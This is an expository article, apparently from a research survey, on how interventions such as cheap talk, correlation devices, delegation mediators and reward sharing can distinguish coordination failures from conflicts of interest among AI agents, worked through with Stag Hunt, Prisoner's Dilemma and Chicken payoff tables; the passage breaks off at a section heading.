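# Interventional tests for coordination failure among AI agents

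## Conflict of interest and coordination failure

An interventional test for coordination failure is an experiment to find out why agents failed to cooperate. Such tests are useful because agents with compatible interests can end up behaving exactly like agents whose interests clash. The experimenter changes one feature of the agents' situation, for instance by letting them exchange messages or giving them a shared reward, keeps the agents themselves the same, and observes whether they then cooperate. Economists have long run such experiments on people. AI researchers now run them on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, and on agents built from large language models.

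Two small games show the difficulty. In each, two players choose between two actions at the same time. Each table cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Stag Hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

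The Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models. The Stag Hunt payoffs are from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) attaches the usual story to them. Two hunters who go after a stag together do very well. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets nothing, while the other catches small game without competition and earns 8, instead of the 7 each earns when both hunt small game.

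Suppose one pair of agents plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect, while another pair plays the Stag Hunt and both hunt hare. Both pairs end in the bottom right cell, and all four agents would have preferred the top left. An observer who knows only what the agents chose and that they all could have done better cannot tell which pair played which game.

### Equilibrium, dominance and risk

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs represent preferences, so they cover everything a player cares about in the outcome, not only money or points.

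An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strictly dominated by defecting, which yields 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A player can work this out without predicting what the other will do. The Stag Hunt has no dominated action, because stag is better if the other player hunts stag (9 rather than 8) and hare is better if the other player hunts hare (7 rather than 0).

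A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats this as a condition to check in each cell of the payoff matrix, by holding the other player's action fixed and seeing whether switching would raise a player's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches rises from 2 to 3. In the Stag Hunt, both cells where the players choose the same action are equilibria. A hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt drops from 9 to 8, and a hunter who switches to hunting stag alone drops from 7 to 0.

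So the Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and the condition for equilibrium does not say which of them the players will reach. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Mutual stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that it is better for both players than the other equilibrium, and it might seem obvious that sensible hunters would end up there. But the choice is a bet on the partner. Let *p* be the probability that a hunter assigns to the other's hunting stag. Hunting stag then pays 9*p* on average, and hunting hare pays 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which comes to 7 + *p*. Stag is at least as good only if

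9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, that is, *p* ≥ 7/8.

A hunter who is 80% sure that the partner will hunt stag should still take the hare, with an expected payoff of 7.8 against 7.2. Mutual hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, a concept developed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric two-by-two game such as this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Hare earns 7.5 against such a partner and stag earns 4.5.

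People drift toward the safer equilibrium. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play this game with the payoffs multiplied by ten, for ten rounds with changing partners. Without messages, 60% of pairs ended in mutual hare, 17% ended in mutual stag, and the remaining 23% mismatched. He also ran a less risky version in which the lone stag hunter got 50 instead of 0, which lowers the critical probability from 7/8 to 2/3. Mutual hare fell to 40%, but mutual stag reached only 21%, and when Charness treated each group of six students as a single observation, he found no significant difference between the versions. The 7/8 threshold is therefore better read as a measure of how much trust the game requires than as a prediction of how often people will trust each other. Across all versions, mutual hare rose from 30% of pairs in the first two rounds to 55% in the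 last two. According to Garrido-Merchán, artificial agents that learn independently and with some noise also select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one.

### Three kinds of failure

A failure is a conflict of interest if some agent gains by deviating from the cooperative outcome even when the others keep to it. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. A failure is a coordination failure if the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium but the agents end up in a worse equilibrium or mismatch their actions. The pair of hare hunters ended up in the worse equilibrium, and 23% of Charness's pairs mismatched, with one student hunting stag and the other hare.

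The two games differ in whether a player earns more by deviating alone than by cooperating with the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone deviator gets 3 instead of 2, while in the Stag Hunt he gets 8 instead of 9. Raising the 8 to 10 would turn the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, although both hunters would still prefer sharing a stag to each catching a hare.

A coordination failure does not require identical interests. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. Either outing, if they go together, is an equilibrium worth 2 to one partner and 1 to the other. If they go to different places, both get 0, which is a coordination failure even though they prefer different outings.

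Whether a failure to cooperate is a conflict of interest or a coordination failure also depends on how much of the interaction counts as the game. The base game is the whole interaction in which cooperation failed, including its repetition and the information the agents have, before any intervention. Suppose that after every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above there is a 3/4 chance of another round with the same partner, so that a match lasts four rounds on average. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. If both use the conditional strategy, each expects 8 points over the match. If both always defect, each expects 4. When the two strategies meet, the defector expects 6 (3 points in the first round and 3 more afterwards) and the conditional cooperator expects 3. These payoffs form a fairly mild Stag Hunt, since a player needs to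 put a probability of only 1/3 on the partner's being a conditional cooperator to be willing to cooperate conditionally too. With these payoffs per round, mutual conditional cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. Two agents who defect in every round of such a match have therefore suffered a coordination failure, even though a single round would be a conflict of interest.

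An agent may also have a competence failure, meaning it cannot carry out the cooperative plan, regardless of what it wants or expects. For example, a hunter who wants the stag and trusts its partner may still misread the payoffs or forget what they agreed.

Observed behaviour alone does not distinguish a conflict of interest from a coordination failure. Each defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma made the best reply to what its partner did, and so did each hare hunter in the Stag Hunt. The games differ in what a player would do if it were confident that the other would cooperate. That situation never comes up in a run of mutual defection, so watching for longer does not help. An agent that always picks the second option because it has misunderstood the rules also leaves the same record.

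Outside the laboratory, there is usually no table of agents' payoffs to look up, and even in a laboratory the printed payoffs may not be the ones people act on. Farrell and Rabin note that when people play the Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes, they often behave as if it were a coordination game, wanting to cooperate only if the other does, as though mutual cooperation carried a psychological reward. If that reward is worth more than 1 point in the table above, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and mutual defection between two such people is a coordination failure.

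Tewolde and colleagues gave six recent models, including Gemini 3 models, single-shot social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used extended reasoning. This is the expected result of a conflict of interest between agents that take the stated payoffs at face value. The reasoning the models wrote before acting also supports this explanation, since they justified most decisions at least partly as maximising their own payoff. In an unfamiliar game, though, such a justification would not show whether the cause was a conflict of interest or a coordination failure. In a Stag Hunt, for example, a self-interested hunter who doubts that its partner will hunt stag hunts hare, and can give the same reason for doing so.

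### Changing the game

An interventional test creates the situation that ordinary play leaves out. The experimenter starts from a base game in which cooperation has failed, changes one feature, holds the agents fixed, and compares their behaviour in the two games. If cooperation appears after the change, the result is recovery. If the failure remains, it is persistence. Four changes matter most here:

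- Cheap talk gives the agents messages that cost nothing, bind no one and cannot be verified.
- A correlation device is a source of signals that advises players how to act but cannot act for them.
- A delegation mediator is a third party that acts for those players who hand it their decision, by a rule they all know in advance.
- Reward mixing replaces each agent's reward by a weighted sum of its own and the others' rewards, and its limiting case is a shared reward, in which all agents receive the same.

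Messages and signals do not change the payoff of any combination of actions, so they can work only by changing what the agents know and expect of one another. A mediator also leaves those payoffs unchanged, but it gives each player the new option of acting through a rule that depends on whether the others have also delegated. Reward mixing changes the payoffs themselves. These differences make the interventions useful for diagnosis, but an observed recovery can have more than one explanation, so the comparison needs controls.

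Holding the agents fixed is hard. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers have to build rule-based and reinforcement-learning agents for one particular mechanism, which makes it difficult to say what "the same" agent would be under another. For example, an agent that has learned to play without messages has no policy for reading them. With such agents, an experimenter can usually keep only the learning algorithm constant and has to retrain the agent in the changed game. A language model can read a plain-language description of either game, so the same model can play both.

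### Why the diagnosis matters

The three kinds of failure call for different remedies. Agents that have failed to coordinate may need a channel, a convention or some other reason to be confident in each other. Agents with a conflict of interest need different incentives, or an arrangement such as repeated interaction or a mediator that makes cooperation in their interest. If an agent cannot do the task, the remedy is a more capable agent. An engineer who mistakes one kind of failure for another can put a lot of work into the wrong remedy, such as a communication protocol for agents that each gain by breaking whatever they agree to.

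Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use a similar division in their survey, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They add a third category, collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. They discuss failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability separately, under risk factors. To address miscoordination, they propose communication, norms and conventions, and better modelling of other agents. For conflict, they propose incentives between agents, trust and credible commitment, cooperative dispositions and outside governance.

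Hammond and colleagues draw a slightly different line from the one between coordination failure and conflict of interest. In their sense, miscoordination requires identical or nearly identical preferences over outcomes. Conflict is any outcome, among agents with partly differing preferences, that leaves room to make someone better off at no one else's expense. Two hunters who both hunt hare would then count as a case of conflict, because they rank the mismatched outcomes differently. A lone hare hunter gets 8 and the partner gets 0. Hammond and colleagues allow some overlap, since they accept that miscoordination can occur where interests are largely but not wholly shared, and they list multiple equilibria among the causes of conflict. For choosing a remedy, it is more useful to ask whether the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium, since that determines whether agents who trusted each other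 would keep to it.

Hammond and colleagues show in one of their own experiments how capable agents with a common aim can still fail. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, already an old model when their report appeared in February 2025, on driving rules for letting emergency vehicles pass. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, while GPT-4 Vision described the road scenes to both. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This is not an interventional test, because the comparison changed the agents rather than the game. But the low failure rate without the special training suggests that the models were capable of the task, and no bonus for clearing the road would help either driver predict which side the other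 was about to choose.

Hammond and colleagues expect that miscoordination will tend to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They make no such forecast for conflict, where more capable agents may also be better at pursuing the selfish option, which could make the outcome worse.

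## What messages, signals, mediators and shared rewards can repair in theory

Ideally rational players understand the game, choose whatever gives them the highest payoff given their beliefs, and know that the others do the same. For such players, a change can make cooperation possible, either by creating a cooperative equilibrium or by giving them a way to reach one that already existed. It can also make cooperation dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the others do. Rational players may still fail to cooperate if cooperation is only one of several equilibria. But if agents fail to cooperate when cooperation is dominant, this suggests that they are incompetent or care about something other than the stated payoffs.

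### Cheap talk

The cheap-talk extension of a game adds a message stage before it. One or both players choose a message from a given set, both see the messages, and they then play the base game with its payoffs unchanged. A strategy now consists of a message to send and a rule that assigns an action to every combination of messages the player might see.

Every equilibrium of the base game survives this extension. Suppose that two hunters choose their messages at random and hunt hare whatever they hear. Neither can gain by choosing its messages more carefully, since its partner ignores them, or by listening, since its partner's messages are random. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the players ignore them. Farrell and Rabin stress that one always exists. Talk can therefore add outcomes to a game without ruling out the original failure.

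They still consider babbling an absurd prediction for people who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This argument applies more easily to language models than to reinforcement-learning agents, which often start with meaningless symbols and have to learn both to use them and to respond to them.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages cannot help rational players. Suppose that, after seeing the messages, a player believes the other will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating then yields 2*q* points on average, and defecting yields 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Messages can change only *q*, and defecting yields 1 point more whatever *q* is.

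In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails in every way that Farrell and Rabin consider. The player making the promise wants to be believed whether or not it plans to cooperate, and has no reason to keep the promise once the other player believes it. The other player does better by defecting even if it believes the promise. Farrell and Rabin add that real prisoners who could speak to each other might make threats, such as to kill an accomplice who confesses. A credible threat like this changes the payoffs, so it is no longer cheap talk. If two agents start to cooperate in a single round merely because they can exchange messages, they were not playing the game as stated rationally. They may dislike breaking promises, for example, or they may have misunderstood the payoffs.

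### Which messages are credible

Talk works best when the players have the same interests and several equally good ways to satisfy them. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse diner at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the diner. If they miss each other, each gets 0, or −2 if stuck alone at the diner. If each picks a good restaurant at random, they meet a third of the time and average 1 point each. They would do just as well by both going to the station because it is the obvious place to meet. If Susan tells Roberto which good restaurant she is going to, each gets 3.

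Susan's message passes two tests. It is self-committing, meaning if she thinks Roberto believes it, she has an incentive to do what she said. It is also self-signalling, meaning she wants him to believe it only if it is true. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, express both tests as inequalities. An action is self-committing if it is the speaker's best action against the listener's best reply to it. A game is self-signalling for the speaker if, whatever action the speaker is going to take, it prefers the listener's best reply to that action over any other reply.

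In the Stag Hunt, the message "I will hunt stag" passes only the first of these tests. A hunter who thinks the other believes the message expects the other to hunt stag, and so expects to earn 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare. But a hunter who plans to hunt hare regardless also wants the other to hunt stag, because he then earns 8 instead of 7. A hunter therefore has reason to send the message whichever animal he plans to hunt. Aumann made this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* and concluded that an agreement to hunt stag gives neither player any information about what the other will do. If each was less than 7/8 sure that the other would hunt stag before they spoke, both should still hunt hare afterwards.

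Farrell argued that a self-committing message is credible enough. Whether he is right depends on whether the speaker expects the listener to believe the message. A hunter who is confident of being believed will keep its word, so the listener is right to believe it. Baliga and Morris describe a more cautious speaker, who thinks the listener will probably ignore the message and play safe but might believe it. With the hunters' payoffs, this speaker should announce stag and then hunt hare, which earns 8 instead of 7 if the listener believes the message. Both arguments are consistent, so experiments are needed to settle the question. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk will do a lot to help the hunters coordinate on stag. Baliga and Morris read the early experimental and evolutionary work as favouring Farrell when both players know the payoffs.

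Aumann's objection becomes harder to escape when a player is unsure what the other wants. Baliga and Morris consider two firms that each decide whether to invest in a new technology. Investing returns 100, but only if both invest. The second firm's cost is 90. The first firm's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. At a cost of 110 it never pays the first firm to invest. Without messages, the second firm's expected gain from investing is at most

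(4/5)(10) + (1/5)(−90) = −10,

so neither firm invests, even when both have low costs and would each gain from investing together.

If the first firm can speak, whether talk helps depends on how each firm is affected when the other invests, regardless of its own decision. If the other's investment lowers a firm's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm has no reason to mislead its partner. High-cost and low-cost firms both report their costs truthfully, and both firms invest whenever both costs are low. If the other's investment instead raises a firm's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm would like its partner to invest anyway and would make the same claim as a low-cost firm. Talk then conveys nothing and no equilibrium includes any investment, even though joint investment is now worth 11 points to each firm rather than 9.

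The same reasoning limits what talk can achieve in the Stag Hunt. Suppose one hunter may be a type that always hunts hare, and the other knows only how likely this is. If the probability is above 1/8, the uninformed hunter can never be 7/8 sure that its partner will hunt stag. Messages cannot reassure it, because both types of partner want it to hunt stag. Baliga and Morris prove that no communication is possible when the listener has only two actions and every type of speaker wants the listener to take the same one. Below 1/8, hunting stag together remains an equilibrium, and the disagreement between Farrell and Aumann applies again.

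The message is suspect because a lone hare hunter earns 8. If that payoff were 6, a hunter planning to hunt hare would prefer the other to hunt hare as well, and "I will hunt stag" would be self-signalling. The change would also lower the required belief that the other will hunt stag from 7/8 to 7/10, so if messages worked better in the altered game, the reason could be either more credible talk or less risk.

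Messages can also supply facts. In another example from Farrell and Rabin, an employer must give a new recruit either a demanding or an undemanding job and does not know whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks both equally likely and, without a message, always chooses the undemanding job, which is better on average. If each type of recruit prefers the job that suits her, she can state her ability and the employer can believe her. If every recruit wants the demanding job, perhaps because it pays more, a claim to high ability conveys nothing. In intermediate cases, where the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, vague messages can be credible where exact ones would not be, because the only exaggerations they allow are too big to be worth making.

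Even if their messages are credible, the couple choosing between the opera and the prize fight may speak at the same time, announce different outings, and be no closer to a decision. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way. They cite a result from Rabin's work that enough rounds of talk guarantee each partner, in any plausible equilibrium, at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, which here is 1 point. That is better than going to different events but well short of efficient, because time spent arguing can use up much of what they would gain.

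The couple could also use messages to simulate a coin flip. Each says "odd" or "even" at random, and they go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they differ. Neither can change the probabilities alone, so each expects 1.5 points, and they never end up apart.

### Correlation devices

A correlation device also coordinates players, but from outside. It draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately sends each player only its own part, which open talk between two players cannot do.

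Let μ(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the device advises one player to take action *a* and the other to take action *b*, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the first player's payoff. The first player is willing to follow the advice *a* if, for every alternative action *a*′,

Σ μ(*a*, *b*) [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other player's actions *b*. This is the obedience condition. It means that a player who hears *a*, works out what the other has probably heard and expects the other to obey cannot gain by doing something else. If the condition holds for both players and for every piece of advice they might receive, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Aumann introduced in 1974. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the device can recreate anything the players could have reached without it.

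No correlated equilibrium includes a strictly dominated action. If *a*′ beats *a* against everything the other player might do, every bracket in the sum is negative, so the condition holds only if the device never recommends *a*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each bracket for the advice to cooperate equals −1, both against a cooperator (2 − 3) and against a defector (0 − 1). Rational players would therefore always follow the device's advice only if it always told both to defect. As with messages, better information about the other player doesn't change the choice of someone who would defect either way.

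In the Stag Hunt, a device can advise both hunters to hunt stag every time, and each will obey if it expects the other to, since 9 exceeds 8. If the device sometimes gives the hunters different advice, the obedience condition for "hunt stag" requires a hunter who hears it to be at least 7/8 sure that the other has heard it too. Like messages, the device does not remove the bad equilibrium, since two hunters who each expect the other to ignore the advice will still hunt hare. But it gives them a common reason to expect the stag hunt. It also avoids Aumann's objection to the messages, because the device, unlike a hunter, gains nothing from what anyone believes.

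Private advice makes a bigger difference in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to yield or keep going.

**Chicken**

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Mutual yielding gives the highest joint payoff, 12, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver would gain by daring. In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one driver dares and the other yields, for a joint payoff of 9. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If the other driver yields with probability *y*, yielding earns an expected 6*y* + 2(1 − *y*) points and daring earns 7*y*. These are equal at *y* = 2/3, where each driver expects 14/3 points, for a joint payoff of about 9.33, and the drivers crash one time in nine.

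A device can also choose among three combinations with equal probability: both drivers yield, only the first dares, or only the second dares. It tells each driver only their own move. A driver advised to dare knows that the other has been told to yield, and gets 7 by obeying. A driver advised to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so obeying gives 4 on average, while daring would give 3.5. Both therefore obey, and the average joint payoff rises to 10.

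The device can raise the joint payoff by recommending mutual yielding more often, until a driver advised to yield is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Suppose it recommends mutual yielding with probability *m* and each of the one-sided outcomes with probability *k*. The obedience condition for yielding is *m*(6 − 7) + *k*(2 − 0) ≥ 0, or *m* ≤ 2*k*. A crash gives both drivers zero, and recommending one does not loosen this condition, so the best device never does. Then *m* + 2*k* = 1, and *m* can be at most 1/2. The best device therefore recommends mutual yielding half the time and each one-sided outcome a quarter of the time, for a joint payoff of 10.5.

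This depends on keeping part of the advice secret. If the drivers could see each other's advice, they would know when both were supposed to yield, and each would dare. With public signals, the players' actions after each signal must form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so in Chicken the joint payoff cannot average more than 9.33. The same limit applies to two drivers who talk to each other, because both know every message they exchange. Farrell and Rabin point out more generally that a mediator can release only the part of the information that the players want to release, which may be impossible in ordinary conversation.

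Chicken also shows that one failure can combine a conflict of interest with a coordination failure. A crash is a coordination failure, and a device can prevent it. The device can also get both drivers to yield some of the time by leaving each unsure what the other will do. But it cannot raise their combined payoff from 10.5 to 12, because both would have to yield every time, and a driver who knew that the other would yield would dare.

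### Delegation mediators

A delegation mediator can follow a different plan for each possible group of delegators. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) treats a mediator that only recommends actions, like a correlation device, as a weaker variant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, rational players can cooperate if the mediator acts for those who delegate to it, but not if it only recommends actions.

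A mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Adding "delegate" as a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma then gives the following payoffs.

**Prisoner's Dilemma with a delegation mediator**

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
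| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The row player earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whether it delegates or defects. Against a delegator, it earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, so it weakly dominates defecting. It also earns strictly more than cooperating directly, whatever the other player chooses. If both players delegate, each earns 2, and neither can gain by switching alone.

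So the mediator produces cooperation in a game with a pure conflict of interest. The players' preferences over the original outcomes have not changed, and each would still like to defect against a cooperator. The mediator removes that opportunity by defecting against any player who refuses to delegate. Recovery after a mediator is added therefore does not show that the players' interests were compatible beforehand.

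Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player gets 1 from either defecting or delegating when the other player is certain to defect. But if there is any chance that the other player will delegate, delegating is strictly better than defecting, whereas hunting stag required a belief of 7/8 that the other player would do the same.

The mediator's action for one player has to depend on whether the others also delegate. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, delegating would be equivalent to cooperating, and defection would strictly dominate it. The mediator therefore has to observe who has delegated, and the players have to trust it to follow the announced rule.

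A similar mediator works in the Stag Hunt. It hunts stag if both players delegate and hare for anyone who delegates alone. If the other player acts for itself, a delegator gets the same as a hare hunter, which is 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if it hunts hare. If the other player delegates, a delegator gets 9 and a hare hunter gets 7. Delegating therefore weakly dominates hunting hare, and both players can hunt stag without risking a 0. The experimenter sees the same recovery in both games, although the mediator protects a cooperator from exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a stag hunter from a partner who loses confidence in the Stag Hunt.

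Chicken needs a harsher rule, under which the mediator yields for both drivers if both delegate, but dares for a driver who delegates alone. A driver who refuses to delegate then gets at most 2, instead of the 6 from delegating, so both delegating is an equilibrium. It earns them the full 12 points, which no correlation device could reach. Monderer and Tennenholtz, who introduced such mediators, proved a general result, reported by Ivanov and colleagues, that in any symmetric game some mediator makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and achieves the highest possible total payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove a related theorem for their benchmark, covering any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the base game.

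### Reward mixing

Reward mixing gives each of two players a weighted sum of both players' rewards, with weight *w* on its own and 1 − *w* on the other's. Setting *w* = 1 leaves the original rewards unchanged, while *w* = 1/2 gives both players the same shared reward, the average of the two originals.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates rather than defects gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2. With mixed rewards, cooperating changes the player's own total by −*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 − 3*w*, whatever the other player does. Cooperation is therefore dominant when *w* is below 2/3 and defection is dominant when *w* is above it, so in both cases the player's best choice doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do.

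Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use such a threshold to measure how hard it is to get agents to cooperate. In a group of *n* agents, each keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which all agents still prefer to cooperate. It lies between 1/*n*, where every agent receives the same reward, and 1, where they need not share any reward. A high level indicates a mild conflict of interest.

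The threshold generally depends on the size of the group. In a public goods game, each of *n* players can contribute to a common fund, which is multiplied by *k* and divided equally. If each player keeps a share *s* of its own reward, a contributed dollar costs the contributor *s* dollars after the exchange and returns *k*/*n*, so contributing pays only if *s* is below *k*/*n*. In the three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues use, the multiplier is 3/2, so each player must give away more than half of its reward. If the multiplier stays the same as the group grows, players eventually have to give away nearly everything. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) finds that some dilemmas do not get harder to resolve as more players join, provided rewards can flow between particular players rather than being spread evenly.

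Sharing rewards affects the Stag Hunt differently. At equal weights, two stag hunters still get 9 each and two hare hunters still get 7 each, but a stag hunter and a hare hunter paired together now get 4 each, the average of 0 and 8.

**Stag Hunt with equal reward weights**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 4, 4 |
| **Hare** | 4, 4 | 7, 7 |

Both equilibria are still there, because a hunter who abandons either of them alone ends up with 4. If *p* is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag is at least as good when

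9*p* + 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 4*p* + 7(1 − *p*), that is, *p* ≥ 3/8.

The required belief has fallen from 7/8 to 3/8. For other weights it is *w* − 1/8, so it falls as the hunters share more. When *w* is below 5/8, the required belief is under one half, and the stag equilibrium is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Noisy independent learners, which tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, should then tend towards hunting stag. Hunting stag becomes a dominant strategy only when *w* is below 1/8, where each hunter weights the other's reward more than seven times as heavily as its own.

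Two agents with exactly the same reward can still fail to coordinate. Willis and colleagues guarantee that a shared reward makes cooperation preferable, but only in social dilemmas, which they define as requiring that one more cooperator always raise the group's total. In the Stag Hunt, a lone switch from hare to stag lowers the total from 14 to 8, so even with a shared reward, a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare should hunt hare too. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about games with a common payoff in general. A central planner can pick the best joint action, but when several are equally good, independent agents still have to settle on the same one.

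Sharing rewards doesn't help Susan and Roberto choose between the three good restaurants. They already get the same reward as each other wherever they meet, so averaging changes nothing. But in Chicken, averaging the rewards with equal weights makes yielding dominant. A driver who yields gets 6 rather than 4.5 if the other driver yields, and 4.5 rather than 0 if the other driver dares.

A shared reward produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by removing the conflict between the agents' interests. In the Stag Hunt, it encourages cooperation by reducing the loss to a hunter who goes for the stag when the other does not. An experimenter who sees only that cooperation recovered cannot tell which of these happened. Ivanov and colleagues object on similar grounds to treating shared rewards as a solution to cooperation, since blending agents' interests makes the setting more cooperative but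 leaves the agents self-interested. If the agents learn from experience, a failure that persists under a shared reward does not settle the cause either. Willis and colleagues note that a team reward can make it hard for an agent to tell what its own actions contributed, so some agents may become "lazy" and leave the work to others.

### Why repetition matters

The result that talk cannot help in the Prisoner's Dilemma holds for a single round. In the repeated match from the previous section, with a 3/4 chance of another round, mutual conditional cooperation and constant defection are both equilibria. A plan that starts with cooperation need no longer be dominated, because the other player can respond to it later.

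Messages can therefore help here for the same reason as in the Stag Hunt. "I will cooperate as long as you do" is self-committing, because a player who expects the other to believe it and act accordingly earns 8 by keeping its word and 6 by always defecting. It is not self-signalling, because a player who plans to always defect also wants a cooperative partner, against whom it earns 6 rather than 4. Farrell and Rabin describe the same problem for two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut their output. The proposal would be self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheater worse off than if the two had never cooperated. With the payoffs here, a defector would have to earn less than 1/3 of a point per round after the first, but a player who keeps defecting can always get at least 1 per round.

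The hunters needed to be 7/8 sure of each other, but conditional cooperators in this match need only be 1/3 sure, so a little talk should be enough to persuade them. Mixing rewards reduces the requirement further. When agents choose between always defecting and cooperating conditionally, the required belief is *w* − 2/3, which reaches zero at *w* = 2/3, the same weight that makes cooperation dominant in a single round.

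Repetition does not guarantee any of this. Willis and colleagues point out in their work on reward transfer that repeating a dilemma without end can create infinitely many equilibria, and players may disagree about which they prefer. Repetition also adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones. If players know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in it, so rational players defect. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues decide at random after each round whether to play another.

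If cooperation recovers when an experimenter adds messages to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents may have been stuck in the worse of two equilibria, so the recovery does not show that talk can overcome a conflict of interest. If the chance of another round is below one half, the same payoffs leave no cooperative equilibrium for messages to select, and the single-round prediction applies again.

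### Predictions for each game

The table gives the predictions for rational players. "Possible" means that the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium after the change, though not the only one. "Dominant" means that cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. For Chicken, the numbers are the highest joint payoffs the players can reach in equilibrium. Of these changes, only cheap talk and correlation devices leave rational players able to cooperate in the Stag Hunt but not in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Players can ignore messages and advice in either game, so a return to cooperation after these changes is more informative than continued failure.

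| Game | Cheap talk | Correlation device | Delegation mediator | Equal reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, one round** | No cooperation | No cooperation | Possible; delegating weakly dominates defecting | Dominant |
| **Stag Hunt** | Possible; credibility disputed | Possible | Possible; delegating weakly dominates hunting hare | Possible; required belief falls from 7/8 to 3/8 |
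| **Chicken** | 9.33 | 10.5 | 12 | 12; yielding is dominant |
| **Choice between equally good restaurants** | Possible; message fully credible | Possible | Possible | No help in choosing |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, 3/4 chance of another round** | Possible; credibility disputed | Possible | Possible | Dominant in each round |

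## Message channels for people and language models in Stag Hunts and social dilemmas

In theory, messages can restore cooperation in a Stag Hunt but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If real agents behaved this way, an experimenter could diagnose a failure just by opening a message channel. But in experiments with people, messages can restore cooperation in both games.

### People in coordination games

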